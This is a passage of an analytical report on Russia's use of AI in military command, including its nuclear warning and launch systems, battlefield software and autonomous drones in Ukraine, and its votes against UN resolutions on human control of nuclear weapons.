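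Dependence on foreign chips is also a practical obstacle. Sokolov found that the Delta Sprut XL, which its Russian maker markets as the country's most powerful AI platform, runs on Intel processors and takes up to 20 Nvidia accelerators that the United States bans from export to Russia. A general who worries about hidden flaws in foreign chips would presumably not want them in systems that handle launch orders.

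Bendett and colleagues (2021) weren't writing about nuclear command, but they found in *Advanced military technology in Russia* that Russia's AI effort concentrated on disrupting an enemy's command and communications and on winning an information advantage early in a war. This also suggests that Russia had priorities other than automating its own launch orders. But if Russia used such tools against American command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, officers in Washington might think a nuclear attack was coming.

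Those who expect more automation point to Moscow's fear of a disarming strike, which faster weapons make worse. With Perimeter, Moscow has also been willing to delegate launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, told students in Tomsk in the 2010s that he was less afraid of NATO than of the possibility that "man might give up the right to strike back to a machine", according to Kyiv Post's *Russian deputy prime minister fears robot-launched nuclear strike*.

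Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, gave a historical version of this argument in an April 2026 presentation. Under the heading "technological predetermination", he listed cases in which new technology shaped war plans, beginning with the railways, telegraphs and mobilisation timetables behind the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's plan for a quick victory over France. If he is right, Russia may automate without its leaders choosing to. They could buy faster sensors and missiles for other reasons, then find that their plans no longer leave time for a person to decide.

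The parallel has a weakness, because some technologies, such as submarines and mobile missiles, allow a leader to wait. In June 2024 Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, was asked whether Russia could stay secure amid competition over AI. He answered that Russia's recent work on nuclear deterrence would protect it for decades, Reuters reported. This was partly a boast, but a government that believed it would have little reason to automate retaliation.

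Centralised control is also a less reliable safeguard against automation than it first appears, because a president who is too distrustful to delegate to a machine could also be unwilling to depend on people. During the coup of August 1991, several commanders reportedly agreed to block any nuclear order from the plotters. A leader who remembers that might want fewer officers in the chain of command, and a program can't refuse an order.

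Stefanovich expected the question of automatic retaliation to return if strategic stability deteriorated rapidly. Since then New START has expired, drones have struck Russia's warning radars, and its satellite coverage has been in doubt, which looks like rapid deterioration. But no official has publicly proposed giving machines launch authority, and Khalin's remark about an automatic mode concerns equipment whose upgrade began before Stefanovich wrote. This supports those who expect restraint, but only weakly, because Russia would probably keep such a change secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

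Russia will probably put more AI into warning, planning and communications but leave the last step to an officer or the president. Stefanovich thinks even this would be dangerous. He worries that officers will judge a situation entirely by a machine's conclusions, a prospect he considers "much more threatening" than the others he discusses. Pavel Podvig's doubts about the officer who turns the key lead to the same concern. If they are right, the danger does not depend entirely on whether Russia automates the last step.

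### What would human control rule out?

At the Valdai Club meeting on 1 October 2026, Vladimir Putin called the limits on AI in security a question of humanity's survival. He recalled Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of September 1983. Vesti reported him as saying that any algorithm would have treated the five missiles on Petrov's screen as clear grounds for launch on warning, while an experienced man doubted the data and was right. According to RT, Putin said the same day that the world needed to work out rules for AI in good time.

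His claim about algorithms is too strong, because programmers could easily write a rule that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. His point is stronger if it is that somebody has to think of that rule beforehand, whereas Petrov could work it out on the spot. His story also applies to early warning, because Petrov's job was to assess data, not to launch missiles. If Putin meant what he said, he should want people to judge the sensor data independently, which is a much bigger demand than having a person make the launch decision.

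Russian statements about human control can mean several things, and they exclude very different machines.

| What the promise requires | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes some part in the process | A machine that is always on and needs nobody | A sensor trigger or timer that a leader switches on in a crisis |
| A person takes the last step before the order goes out | Sensor triggers and timers | A crew that turns a key because a program has reported an attack |
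| People check the warning against information of their own | A decision that rests on one program's assessment | Programs that collect data, track missiles and prepare options |

Stefanovich's phrase about a person who remains in the chain could mean just the weakest of these promises, which even the fully automatic designs that Soviet commanders rejected would have met, since somebody had to switch them on. Karakaev's statement matches the middle one, at least for the ordinary command system. Suchkov's account of the North Korean launch comes closest to the strictest, but it describes one occasion, and no published rule requires Russian crews to work that way every time.

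Other nuclear powers' pledges leave similar gaps. The November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents covers the decision to launch but not the warning that leads to it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) takes the agreement as a sign of growing consensus.

### Could an outsider check?

Under New START, American inspectors could visit Russian bases and count warheads, but they couldn't check human control this way. If Russia showed them an officer in a command post whose key had to turn before an order could go out, they would learn only that the key was necessary that day, in that mode. If the equipment has a second mode, as Khalin wrote, an operator could select it after they left. The inspectors would learn more by reading the program's code, but they would have to be sure that the same code was running everywhere. No government,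 including their own, would agree to such an inspection, because the inspectors would also learn a great deal about how to attack the system.

Outsiders sometimes obtain indirect evidence, such as the procurement records and the poster about Object 1335, but only by accident and mostly years later. Such evidence might eventually reveal that Russia broke a promise of human control, but outsiders can't use it to verify that Russia is keeping one now.

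Some of Shakirov's eight recommendations would help with the smaller problem of working out what the promise means. The five recognised nuclear powers already have a joint glossary of nuclear terms, and he suggests adding entries on AI and on the security of command systems. An agreed definition of "automatic" would make it harder for a government to claim that a sensor trigger is under human control because a president once switched it on. He also proposes that governments set out their worst fears about AI in nuclear command, work out how to prevent each one, and learn from industries with more experience of safety audits.

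Moscow and Washington long ago agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other equipment that each used to monitor arms control treaties. Shakirov also asks whether they could extend this practice to AI in nuclear forces, for example by putting some systems off limits to cyberattack. Breaches would be hard to prove, because a cyberattack leaves fewer traces than a missile strike. But each side would have a reason to keep its hackers out of the other's warning network, because an intrusion discovered there during a crisis could look like the start of an attack.

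## 2022 to 2026: the war in Ukraine and machine-assisted decisions

Outsiders can't inspect Russia's nuclear command, but they can learn a good deal about how its army uses software in Ukraine. Ukrainian engineers take apart the Russian drones they recover, and the Russian engineers who write much of the software discuss it on Telegram. Outsiders can use these sources to work out which decisions the Russian military hands to machines under pressure, and then ask how far the same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons.

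### The network that was meant to connect everything

Since the early 2000s the Defence Ministry has been trying to build a single command network for all its forces. Russian officers call it the automated command and control system for forces and weapons. It is supposed to connect sensors, commanders and weapons at every level, from frontline units to the country's leaders. If a drone spotted a column of tanks, the network would mark its position on every relevant map, help a commander choose a response and pass the order to an artillery battery. The battery could fire sooner because nobody would have to copy coordinates by hand.

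According to a 2026 CSIS study, the fullest public account, the ministry began with standards for terminology, equipment and data. The part for frontline units, the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, was reportedly used in a large exercise in 2016 and in production by 2018. It was supposed to give units a live picture of the battlefield over secure radios. Reports from the field described unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and poor resistance to jamming.

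CSIS blames organisation more than technology. Besides the institutes' weakness in modern software, it found that the information that designers needed was split among several bodies, none of them clearly accountable for it. Some of the standards were also out of date and didn't properly cover how different systems should work together.

Russian soldiers improvised with civilian apps. They marked targets in AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, until a version containing spyware circulated in early 2025 and copied their locations and files. They also streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. The Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it because they had nothing as good.

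CSIS infers the network's limited success mainly from what frontline units lack and what they use instead. This is good evidence about the lower levels of command but weaker evidence about the top, where a working system could stay secret. The study doesn't discuss nuclear command. Its Telegram sources are also biased, since engineers there have reason to praise their own programs. CSIS acknowledges that public information is a limited basis for judging how much AI is in Russian command systems.

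### Separate tools and a new drone force

Colonel Sergei Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's new Unmanned Systems Forces, said that drones carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions in the war and that Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day. He may have overstated the role of drones to promote his new branch, but even a much lower figure would explain why the military turned to software that does one job well, such as connecting a drone to a gun.

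CSIS describes a widely used set of apps for aiming artillery. A drone pilot puts the crosshair on a target and presses once. The first app works out the coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet, where a second program uses stored firing tables to calculate how to aim the gun. An officer passes the result to the gun crew. When the first shell lands, the pilot marks the spot and the program corrects the aim. The time from detection to impact fell from hours to minutes. The software now does the map reading and arithmetic, while people still choose the target, order the shot and fire the gun.

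Managing the drones proved harder. The Unmanned Systems Forces were still taking shape in early 2025, when Russian military scholars admitted that the country had no full system for controlling drones and was 18 months to two years behind Ukraine. Units fly many incompatible models, compete for the same radio frequencies and regularly jam each other. In September 2025 the ministry convened a technical council to design a common management system. Much of the training takes place in private drone schools, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a companion to the same researcher's CSIS study. These schools teach students to use new equipment sooner than state institutions do, and the students' complaints go directly to the engineers.

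The ministry's own attempt to close the gap is Svod, which Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced in August 2025. CSIS couldn't tell whether it was a new system or a reworked version of earlier projects. In December Belousov ordered every force grouping to have it by September 2026. Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister for digital technology, told *Kommersant* on 24 November 2026 that the ministry had met the deadline, because all six groupings were using parts of Svod "to some extent". Partial use is a low standard for meeting the deadline, and Shcherbinin added that the ministry still had to train instructors, add users and connect more services.

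Shcherbinin described Svod as a set of services that report on the air, ground and radio-spectrum situation and let neighbouring units exchange target data. He distinguished it from an automated system for commanding troops. So the ministry's main new battlefield system has a much narrower purpose than the single network it once planned. *Kommersant*'s *Defence Ministry to Take On IT Development Critical for the Army* (2026) reports that the ministry also wants to write its most important software itself, work it previously left entirely to defence companies.

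### From drone video to strike

Drones also supply the data for programs that could replace their pilots. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a database of enemy losses caused by drones, and in August the ministry released a video of staff showing it to him. CSIS thinks the video was partly propaganda but still informative. The software collects footage and reports from drone pilots and links each recording to the pilot's personal number, which makes it harder for pilots to claim someone else's hits. Instructors use the recordings to see whether a pilot is improving, and engineers use them to train AI.

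Before engineers can train a neural network on video, somebody has to mark the vehicles in the images and say what they are. Engineers then show the network thousands of labelled images and adjust it until its answers match the labels. The result is a detector, a program that draws a box around part of a new image, names the object and gives a confidence score. Engineers can copy the detector onto a small computer inside a drone. The detector will become less accurate as camouflage, seasons and vehicles change, so the drone maker Kronshtadt advertises a system that retrains detectors at airbases or in the field, using only the customer's footage.

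No published evidence connects the ministry's database to a particular weapon, but the V2U, a drone that Ukraine has recovered, is an example of the kind of weapon this process can produce. It carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and has an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian specialists found that it contains an Nvidia computer, designed to run neural networks, mounted on a Chinese circuit board. The drone reportedly uses a trained version of YOLO, an object detector that anyone can download.

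Cheaper drones use a simpler method. The pilot selects an object on the screen, and a program steers the drone towards it by tracking its contrast and movement. The program does not identify the object as a tank or a tractor, because the pilot has already made that judgement. According to figures that Bondar cites, Russian units launched about 2,200 drones of one such model in September 2025.

Some drones use fibre-optic cables or onboard programs mainly because defenders try to jam the pilot's radio link before the drone arrives. A cable keeps the pilot in control, but it adds weight and reduces the drone's range and explosive charge. An onboard program avoids these drawbacks.

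| | Who picks the target | If jamming starts | Last chance to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flown by radio | The pilot | The pilot loses control | While the link works |
| Drone with target lock | The pilot | It keeps following the chosen object | While the link works |
| V2U without a modem | Probably software | There is no link to cut | Before launch |

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone with target lock flies for about 18 seconds without a pilot if jamming cuts its link 500 metres from the target. At the same speed, a V2U that searches for targets 50 kilometres away flies for half an hour, and a bus or an ambulance could drive into the area after a person has made the last decision.

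Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have steered or recalled them. But the missing modem doesn't prove that software chose the targets, since a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without help. The V2U's onboard computer might be there only for navigation, because the drone flies without satellite signals. Ukrainian accounts of V2Us searching for and selecting targets are more direct evidence, but they come from one side in the war, so "likely" seems about right.

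Gerald Mako states that human commanders still make the final decision to attack. If Bondar is right, this is true of the V2U only in the sense that somebody decides to launch it. The drone is also hard to reconcile with Russia's 2025 submission to the UN, which listed continuous monitoring by an operator and an emergency stop as ways to reduce risk, because neither is possible without a modem. Russia's diplomats could reply that their definition of autonomous weapons excludes the V2U. According to Bondar, Russia has kept developing the drone even though it has caused civilian casualties.

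The V2U still looks like an exception. Kronshtadt has promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but Bondar found no confirmed use of them in combat. The maker of a more expensive attack drone says it hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and Russian reports credit improved AI guidance, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had steered the attack drone all the way.

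### The statement of 24 November 2026

In the same interview, Shcherbinin said that the ministry was introducing AI to analyse the battlefield and support command, and that some of it was already in combat trials. According to *Kommersant*, such systems combine data from sensors, satellites and public sources into a constantly updated model of the situation, in which AI identifies objects and the connections between them. The systems can then recommend what to attack and which available weapon to use, based on speed, range, accuracy and cost. Shcherbinin compared them with products from the American companies Palantir and Anduril.

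This is an official admission that Russia is working on software that recommends targets, but Shcherbinin did not say which functions are being tested. He described what this class of system can do and then said that "some" solutions were in trials, which could mean target recommendations or only the merging of intelligence reports. The state news agency RIA Novosti went further than *Kommersant* and wrote of AI for "making decisions" in battle. A program that recommends a target leaves a decision to a person, at least formally, and Russian military journals say that this person should be the commander. Neither news report mentions a rule on how much time the commander must have, or what the commander must check, before accepting a recommendation.

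Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that Russia consistently stresses the human role in military AI. A week earlier, the state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* had reported that developers in Russia and several other countries were working on software to direct AI agents that scout and select targets, and may also fire. These statements can both be true if the human role is limited to assigning the agents their task.

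Shcherbinin also described what the ministry calls military-technical experiments. If regulations don't yet allow a tool into general use, the ministry can try it with a limited group of users on a separate part of the network and write the requirements afterwards, *Kommersant* reported. This is a sensible way to learn about a new technology if somebody is willing to end an experiment that goes badly, but a tool that helps units hit more targets will be hard to take away in the middle of a war.

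CSIS had found no certified language models in operational use in the Russian military, but by November 2026 the ministry was running a language model on a confidential network to answer questions and make recommendations. It was also running a group of AI agents for restricted documents. Shcherbinin said more than 1,400 people had used the agents in a single day, according to the ministry's television channel, Zvezda. The examples he gave were office work, such as searching regulations and summarising long documents. Such work still matters for command because, according to CSIS, preparing and approving documents takes up more than 55 percent of commanders' time when they plan and run an operation.

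### Does any of this carry over to nuclear command?

There is no public evidence that Svod, the drone detectors or the systems in combat trials are part of Russia's nuclear command, so any connection is an inference.

Shared software would make it easier to transfer AI tools from drones to missile warning. Astra Linux's makers market it as a single system for command networks, servers and weapons, and organisations within the ministry can get Platform-GNS, the program for training image detectors, free of charge. Engineers at a missile-warning centre who wanted to recognise objects in satellite pictures could probably start with the tools that drone programmers use. But they might not want to, because the worry about hidden flaws in foreign chips would apply to drone parts too. Bondar reports that American companies made more than half of the 705 AI-related components identified in Russian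 drones.

The habit of trusting a program's output may spread to nuclear command more easily than the programs themselves. An officer who has spent years approving a computer's list of targets could later serve in a warning centre or on the General Staff. In Ukraine such trust can be reasonable, because the results come back quickly. At Ishtuganov's rate of 300 targets a day, a program that misidentified one in a hundred would make about 90 mistakes a month, and drone video would expose many of them. A warning crew may never see a real attack, so an officer who brought the same trust to that job would have almost no chance to discover that it was misplaced. The Strategic Rocket Forces now have their own drone service, so some troops in the nuclear forces are probably learning this habit already.

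The V2U drone is the most worrying precedent, because its designers seem to have removed the operator so that it could still attack after losing its radio link. Perimeter was also built for use when communications failed, but by most accounts Soviet commanders left its final decision to a duty crew. The difference is probably due to the stakes, since a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people, far more than a drone that picks the wrong lorry. Launch orders also have backup routes, including Perimeter's own rockets, so jamming gives planners much less reason to remove the crews.

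Nuclear orders also travel through a separate network, Kazbek, with its own terminals and codes. This should keep a faulty battlefield program from sending anything into the launch chain, though it wouldn't stop engineers from deliberately installing a copy of the program there.

Political control is probably a stronger barrier. Drone software spread quickly because the ministry tolerated volunteers and garage workshops, and Belousov told military correspondents that he was satisfied with this decentralised approach. Nobody could add a program to the launch chain that way, because the General Staff would have to approve it, and probably the president too. The military-technical experiments show that the ministry can relax its own rules for AI, but *Kommersant*'s account of them doesn't mention the nuclear forces.

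Battlefield AI could also increase the danger of nuclear war even if it is never used in nuclear command. RBC's *The Economist Warned of the Risk of Wars That People Will Not Have Time to Stop* (2026) summarises the fear that two armies using AI could escalate a clash faster than people can assess the consequences. The criteria for choosing a weapon in Shcherbinin's interview, which are speed, range, accuracy and cost, are sensible, but none of them reflects how an enemy would interpret the strike. In a war with NATO, a program using them might recommend attacking a radar because it was within range and cheap to hit, even though the radar also warned of nuclear attack. American officials worried about this kind of misunderstanding when Ukrainian drones hit the Armavir radars. A Russian commander could still refuse the recommendation, but only if he knew what the radar was for and had time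 to think about it.

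## 2023 to 2026: Russia votes against UN texts on military AI and nuclear command

No treaty specifically limits the software that Russian units use to find targets in Ukraine, or any AI that Russia might add to its nuclear command. The UN General Assembly has begun to set out what it expects in both areas, in six non-binding resolutions adopted between 2023 and 2025. Russia voted against all of them. Three were on autonomous weapons, two on military AI in general and one on AI in nuclear command.

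The table gives only the votes in the full Assembly (the plenary), which take place after those in the First Committee. The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Plenary vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Russia | Other nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 | Against | India |
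| 2 December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | Against | North Korea |
| 24 December 2024 | Military AI | 159 | 2 | 5 | Against | North Korea |
| 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Israel, North Korea, United States |
| 1 December 2025 | Military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Israel, North Korea, United States |
| 1 December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, United States |

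Committee totals usually differ slightly from plenary totals, often because some delegations miss one of the two votes. For example, the committee passed the nuclear command text by 115 votes to 8, according to Transcend Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a more recent total, which matches none of the plenary votes above and probably comes from the committee's vote in autumn 2026.

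In December 2024, North Korea was the only other country to vote against the military AI text. A year later the United States, which had opposed none of the earlier resolutions, joined Russia in voting against all three. But the two governments object to different things. In the United States' *Explanation of vote* on the military AI text, the Trump administration rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and offered to discuss the subject with other countries outside the UN. Russia wants to discuss it inside the UN and under the CCW, in bodies that decide by consensus.

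### The text Mexico proposed

Mexico began consultations on the nuclear command text in July 2025 and introduced it to the First Committee on 30 October. Its delegate stressed that the draft would cost the UN nothing and create no new process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The committee approved the draft the next day, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly voting record. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the risks of AI in nuclear command.

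The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out two main concerns. The first is that AI could weaken human oversight of nuclear weapons and leave people less time to react, above all when deciding whether to launch. The second is that AI systems can malfunction, give intruders a way in, or produce "hallucinations" (plausible but false output). The preamble also acknowledges that AI could help verify disarmament.

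Four numbered paragraphs follow:

1. The Assembly demands that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, people keep control and oversight of the systems that command them, including systems that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish policies confirming that command systems with AI will remain under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks these states to tell other governments how they put this into practice, voluntarily and as far as their security allows.
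3. It stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings would work out.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

The resolution's first paragraph covers every nuclear command system, with or without AI, which is broader than the title suggests. It would therefore apply to Perimeter even if that system runs entirely on fixed rules. But the paragraph doesn't define human control, so a government could claim that even a sensor trigger meets the demand if a leader has to switch it on.

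The second paragraph would be harder to get around, since a sensor trigger arguably initiates the decision by itself. But it covers only systems that use AI, and there is very little evidence that Perimeter does. The term "nuclear-weapon states" also normally means the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, which would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Even so, to comply with the second paragraph, Russia would have had to publish a policy on AI in nuclear command and explain how it worked. Its nuclear decrees are public but don't mention AI, and outsiders can't read its 2022 concept on AI weapons.

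### Russia's objections

On 30 October, the day before the committee voted, Russia's delegate explained why the country would vote no. According to UN Transcripts, whose machine-made text may contain errors, the delegate called the initiative "clearly premature" because states share no definition of artificial intelligence or of human control. Without agreed terms, the delegate said, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations. Russia also thought it "counterproductive" to separate nuclear AI from wider strategic stability, and wanted states with nuclear weapons to lead the discussion. It urged other delegations to vote no as well.

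Russia's complaint about definitions has some merit, since even Russian officials and analysts don't all seem to mean the same thing by human control. But in its text, Mexico asked states to develop common understandings, which is the work Russia said was missing. A state that found the terms too vague could reasonably have abstained, or voted for the text and recorded a reservation.

Russia's preference for talks among nuclear-armed states is also partly reasonable, because only these states can change how their warning centres operate. A detailed agreement between Russia and the United States would do more to prevent an accidental war than a resolution supported by 118 states. Australia, which voted for the resolution, told the committee that the nuclear-weapon states were ultimately responsible for managing the risks, and encouraged Mexico to keep working with them.

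These talks are not taking place. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. Russia is partly responsible. In its report to the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it made clear that it would not pursue risk-reduction measures through the group of five recognised nuclear powers, according to Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow*, a newsletter article on the report. That refusal is inconsistent with asking the Assembly to leave the subject to the nuclear powers. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Putin, Trump and Xi promised in Shenzhen in November 2026 could change this, but it does not yet have a date or an agenda.

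"Premature" is also hard to take as a general principle, because Russia supports early rules for other technologies. On the day of the vote on nuclear command, the Assembly adopted the resolution "No first placement of weapons in outer space" by 123 votes to 52, with 5 abstentions. It urged states to start work on a treaty based on a draft that Russia and China had introduced in 2008. The phrase "no first placement" implies that nobody has put such weapons in space yet, whereas in Geneva Russia complained for years about discussing weapons that did not exist.

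Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, drew a similar contrast in one speech to the First Committee (Vorontsov, 2025, *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). He said Russia was ready to discuss legally binding agreements on information security, but that there were "no convincing grounds" for additional restrictions on weapons that use AI. He praised a new UN body on information security partly because it would decide by consensus, even on procedure.

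A simpler and better explanation for these positions is that Russia accepts new rules when it helps write them and can block what it dislikes, and resists rules that a majority could adopt without it. In the same statement opposing Mexico's text, Russia also opposed a UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament. Its delegate warned that a verification system designed without Russian experts would have to be "renegotiated from scratch" in any future negotiations involving Russia. Many powerful states feel the same way about rules that others write for them, and a country has good reason to be careful about who defines terms for its nuclear forces. But this objection is separate from the one about definitions, so better definitions wouldn't remove it.

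### Why Britain, France and the United States also voted no

France spoke for all three countries after the committee vote on 31 October. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) explains their vote on Mexico's text in one sentence, which says the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the next sentence, the three governments repeated their own commitment to human control over nuclear weapons.

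This is a weak reason for voting no. The preamble did mention one benefit, the verification of disarmament. Australia also wanted more balance and more attention to opportunities, but it voted for the text. Japan, which depends on American nuclear protection, also raised the balance between opportunity and risk, and it abstained. The three Western powers may also have disliked the word "demands" or the request to publish their policies, but they did not say so.

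In explaining their votes, the Western governments accepted that people should keep control but complained about the tone of the text. Russia questioned whether states were ready to make any such commitment, and its delegate gave no assurance that Russian officers or leaders would keep control. Russia could easily have given one, since its officials had been doing so at home for years.

### Does a no vote mean support for automated launch?

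Nine countries voted no in the plenary. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic have no nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States do, but they had already promised to keep people in control of them and repeated the promise when explaining their votes. Russia, Israel and North Korea were the only nuclear-armed countries that voted no without having made that promise.

China abstained, although it had joined the United States in a promise of human control a year earlier. India and Pakistan also abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The vote is therefore a good guide to which countries want the Assembly to make demands about nuclear forces, but it does not reliably show which countries might let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

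In the transcript, Russia's delegate does not object to the sentence about systems that initiate decisions by themselves or claim a right to use them. Either statement would have made the vote stronger evidence. If Perimeter has an automatic mode, as the retired general Viktor Khalin wrote, a government that wanted to keep it would have voted no, but so would a government that always keeps an officer at the last step and doesn't want foreigners setting rules for its command posts. The vote doesn't show which of these describes Russia. A separate vote on the first paragraph, which the committee's procedures allow, would be more informative because a state could then support human control and still reject the request to publish its policies.

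The vote fits Russia's attitude to transparency. In its 2026 report, as quoted in Strategic Simplicity, Russia argued that automatically increasing transparency was not a "fail-safe way to reduce strategic risks", and that a badly considered policy could increase them. This argument has some merit for launch procedures, because the details could help an attacker. But Mexico's text let each state decide how much its security allowed it to reveal. Russia could have met the request with a paragraph or two, and it wrote something close to that a few months later.

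### Promises to keep people in control

The nuclear powers began making formal promises in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. That June, Britain announced that its nuclear weapons would remain under human political control however it used AI. In August, the United States, Britain and France made a joint promise in a working paper for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paul Dean, an American arms control official, later said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. China agreed to a shorter statement with the United States in November 2024, but Russia did not.

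The promises differ mainly in how much of the work before a launch they cover. This table uses the wording collected by the Arms Control Association and, for Russia, the translation in Strategic Simplicity.

| Who | When | What people will control | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Probably, since these inform the decision |
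| China and the United States | November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| Russia | Spring 2026 | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

None of these promises is legally binding, and governments can abandon them. The United States has so far kept its policy through a change of president. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing and for executing the president's decisions. Congress set a narrower requirement in the defence act for 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. That wording doesn't cover the warning that leads to the decision.

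Until 2026, the nearest Russian equivalent was the country's 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, which listed ways to control weapons that use AI. The General Assembly had requested such submissions in its 2024 resolution on military AI, which Russia voted against. The Arms Control Association lists the submission among the nuclear powers' statements on human control, but the sentence it quotes, which calls such control an important constraint, is about weapons in general. That makes it weak evidence of Russia's position on nuclear command, where the stakes and procedures are different.

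Russia came closer to a nuclear pledge in the report it submitted before the treaty's review conference opened on 27 April 2026. It repeated that the president decides on nuclear use and wrote that it ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the nuclear field, with strict control by the country's top military and political leaders. It added that "against the backdrop of technological progress" this approach remained "an absolute constant". Strategic Simplicity welcomed the statement as encouraging and said its author had not seen Russia make one like it before.

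The Russian passage is mostly equivalent in form to the other pledges. Russia put it in an official document for the members of a treaty, much as the three Western powers did in 2022, and the Arms Control Association now counts all five recognised nuclear powers as having committed themselves to the principle. The content is harder to compare, because the passage mentions technological progress but not AI, and describes what Russia already does instead of promising what it will do. Its wording is also ambiguous. "The field of nuclear weapons" could include early warning, but "decisive" could refer only to the last step, such as an officer turning a key.

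The report also repeats the 2024 decree's principle of centralised command, which was already hard to reconcile with Perimeter. It adds that control over Russian nuclear weapons is "not transferred to anyone". Russia was responding to the charge that it had handed weapons to Belarus, so it probably didn't have its own duty crews in mind.

In October 2025 Russia's delegate argued that any declaration on this subject would be speculative until states agreed on definitions. States had still agreed on none by April 2026, when Russia made a declaration of its own. This suggests Russia was more opposed to the General Assembly writing a promise of human control than to making one.

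### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The review conference seemed a good place to turn these separate promises into a joint one. All five recognised nuclear powers belong to the treaty and had by then made some statement on human control. Brazil, the New Agenda Coalition (a group of states that campaigns for disarmament) and the much larger Non-Aligned Movement had all raised the issue in working papers. Strategic Simplicity, written before the conference, expressed hope that Russia's new sentence might open the way to agreed language.

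There were also reasons to expect little. The treaty's members adopt their final document by consensus and had last done so in 2010, so a dispute about another subject could block a sentence on AI that nobody opposed. In its report, Russia also made nuclear disarmament and risk reduction depend on the general security situation, which it considered too poor for new measures. It committed to continuing some older measures, including notifications and communication lines with other nuclear powers.

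The diplomat Andrey Belousov, who shares his name with the defence minister, led Russia's delegation. His speech to the conference's disarmament committee on 5 May, *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Belousov, 2026), began with Russia's record of reducing its arsenal and its proposals for replacing treaties that had lapsed. At a seminar on the conference's results that PIR Center held with the Moscow university MGIMO, participants discussed disagreements over adopting the final document, the Iranian and Israeli nuclear programmes, and the conduct of the three Western nuclear powers (PIR Center, 2026).

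In July, after the New York conference, the Arms Control Association still found no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations.

States without nuclear weapons have continued to raise the issue. On 4 December 2026, the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended a conference at the UN by calling for human control of nuclear weapons because of the risks from AI. According to *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026), a report in the Mexican newspaper Zócalo, the treaty has 75 members and the nuclear powers did not attend the conference. The call is unlikely to influence Russia, which told the First Committee in 2025 that it found even references to the treaty unacceptable.

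### Summits without Russia

Some governments have tried to set standards for military AI outside the UN, at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023 and did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. South Korea hosted the next in September 2024. That summit's outcome document, the "Blueprint for Action", includes a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that closely follows the 2022 Western pledge. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the document. Russia took no part, so its absence from the list of supporters does not mean it considered and rejected that sentence.

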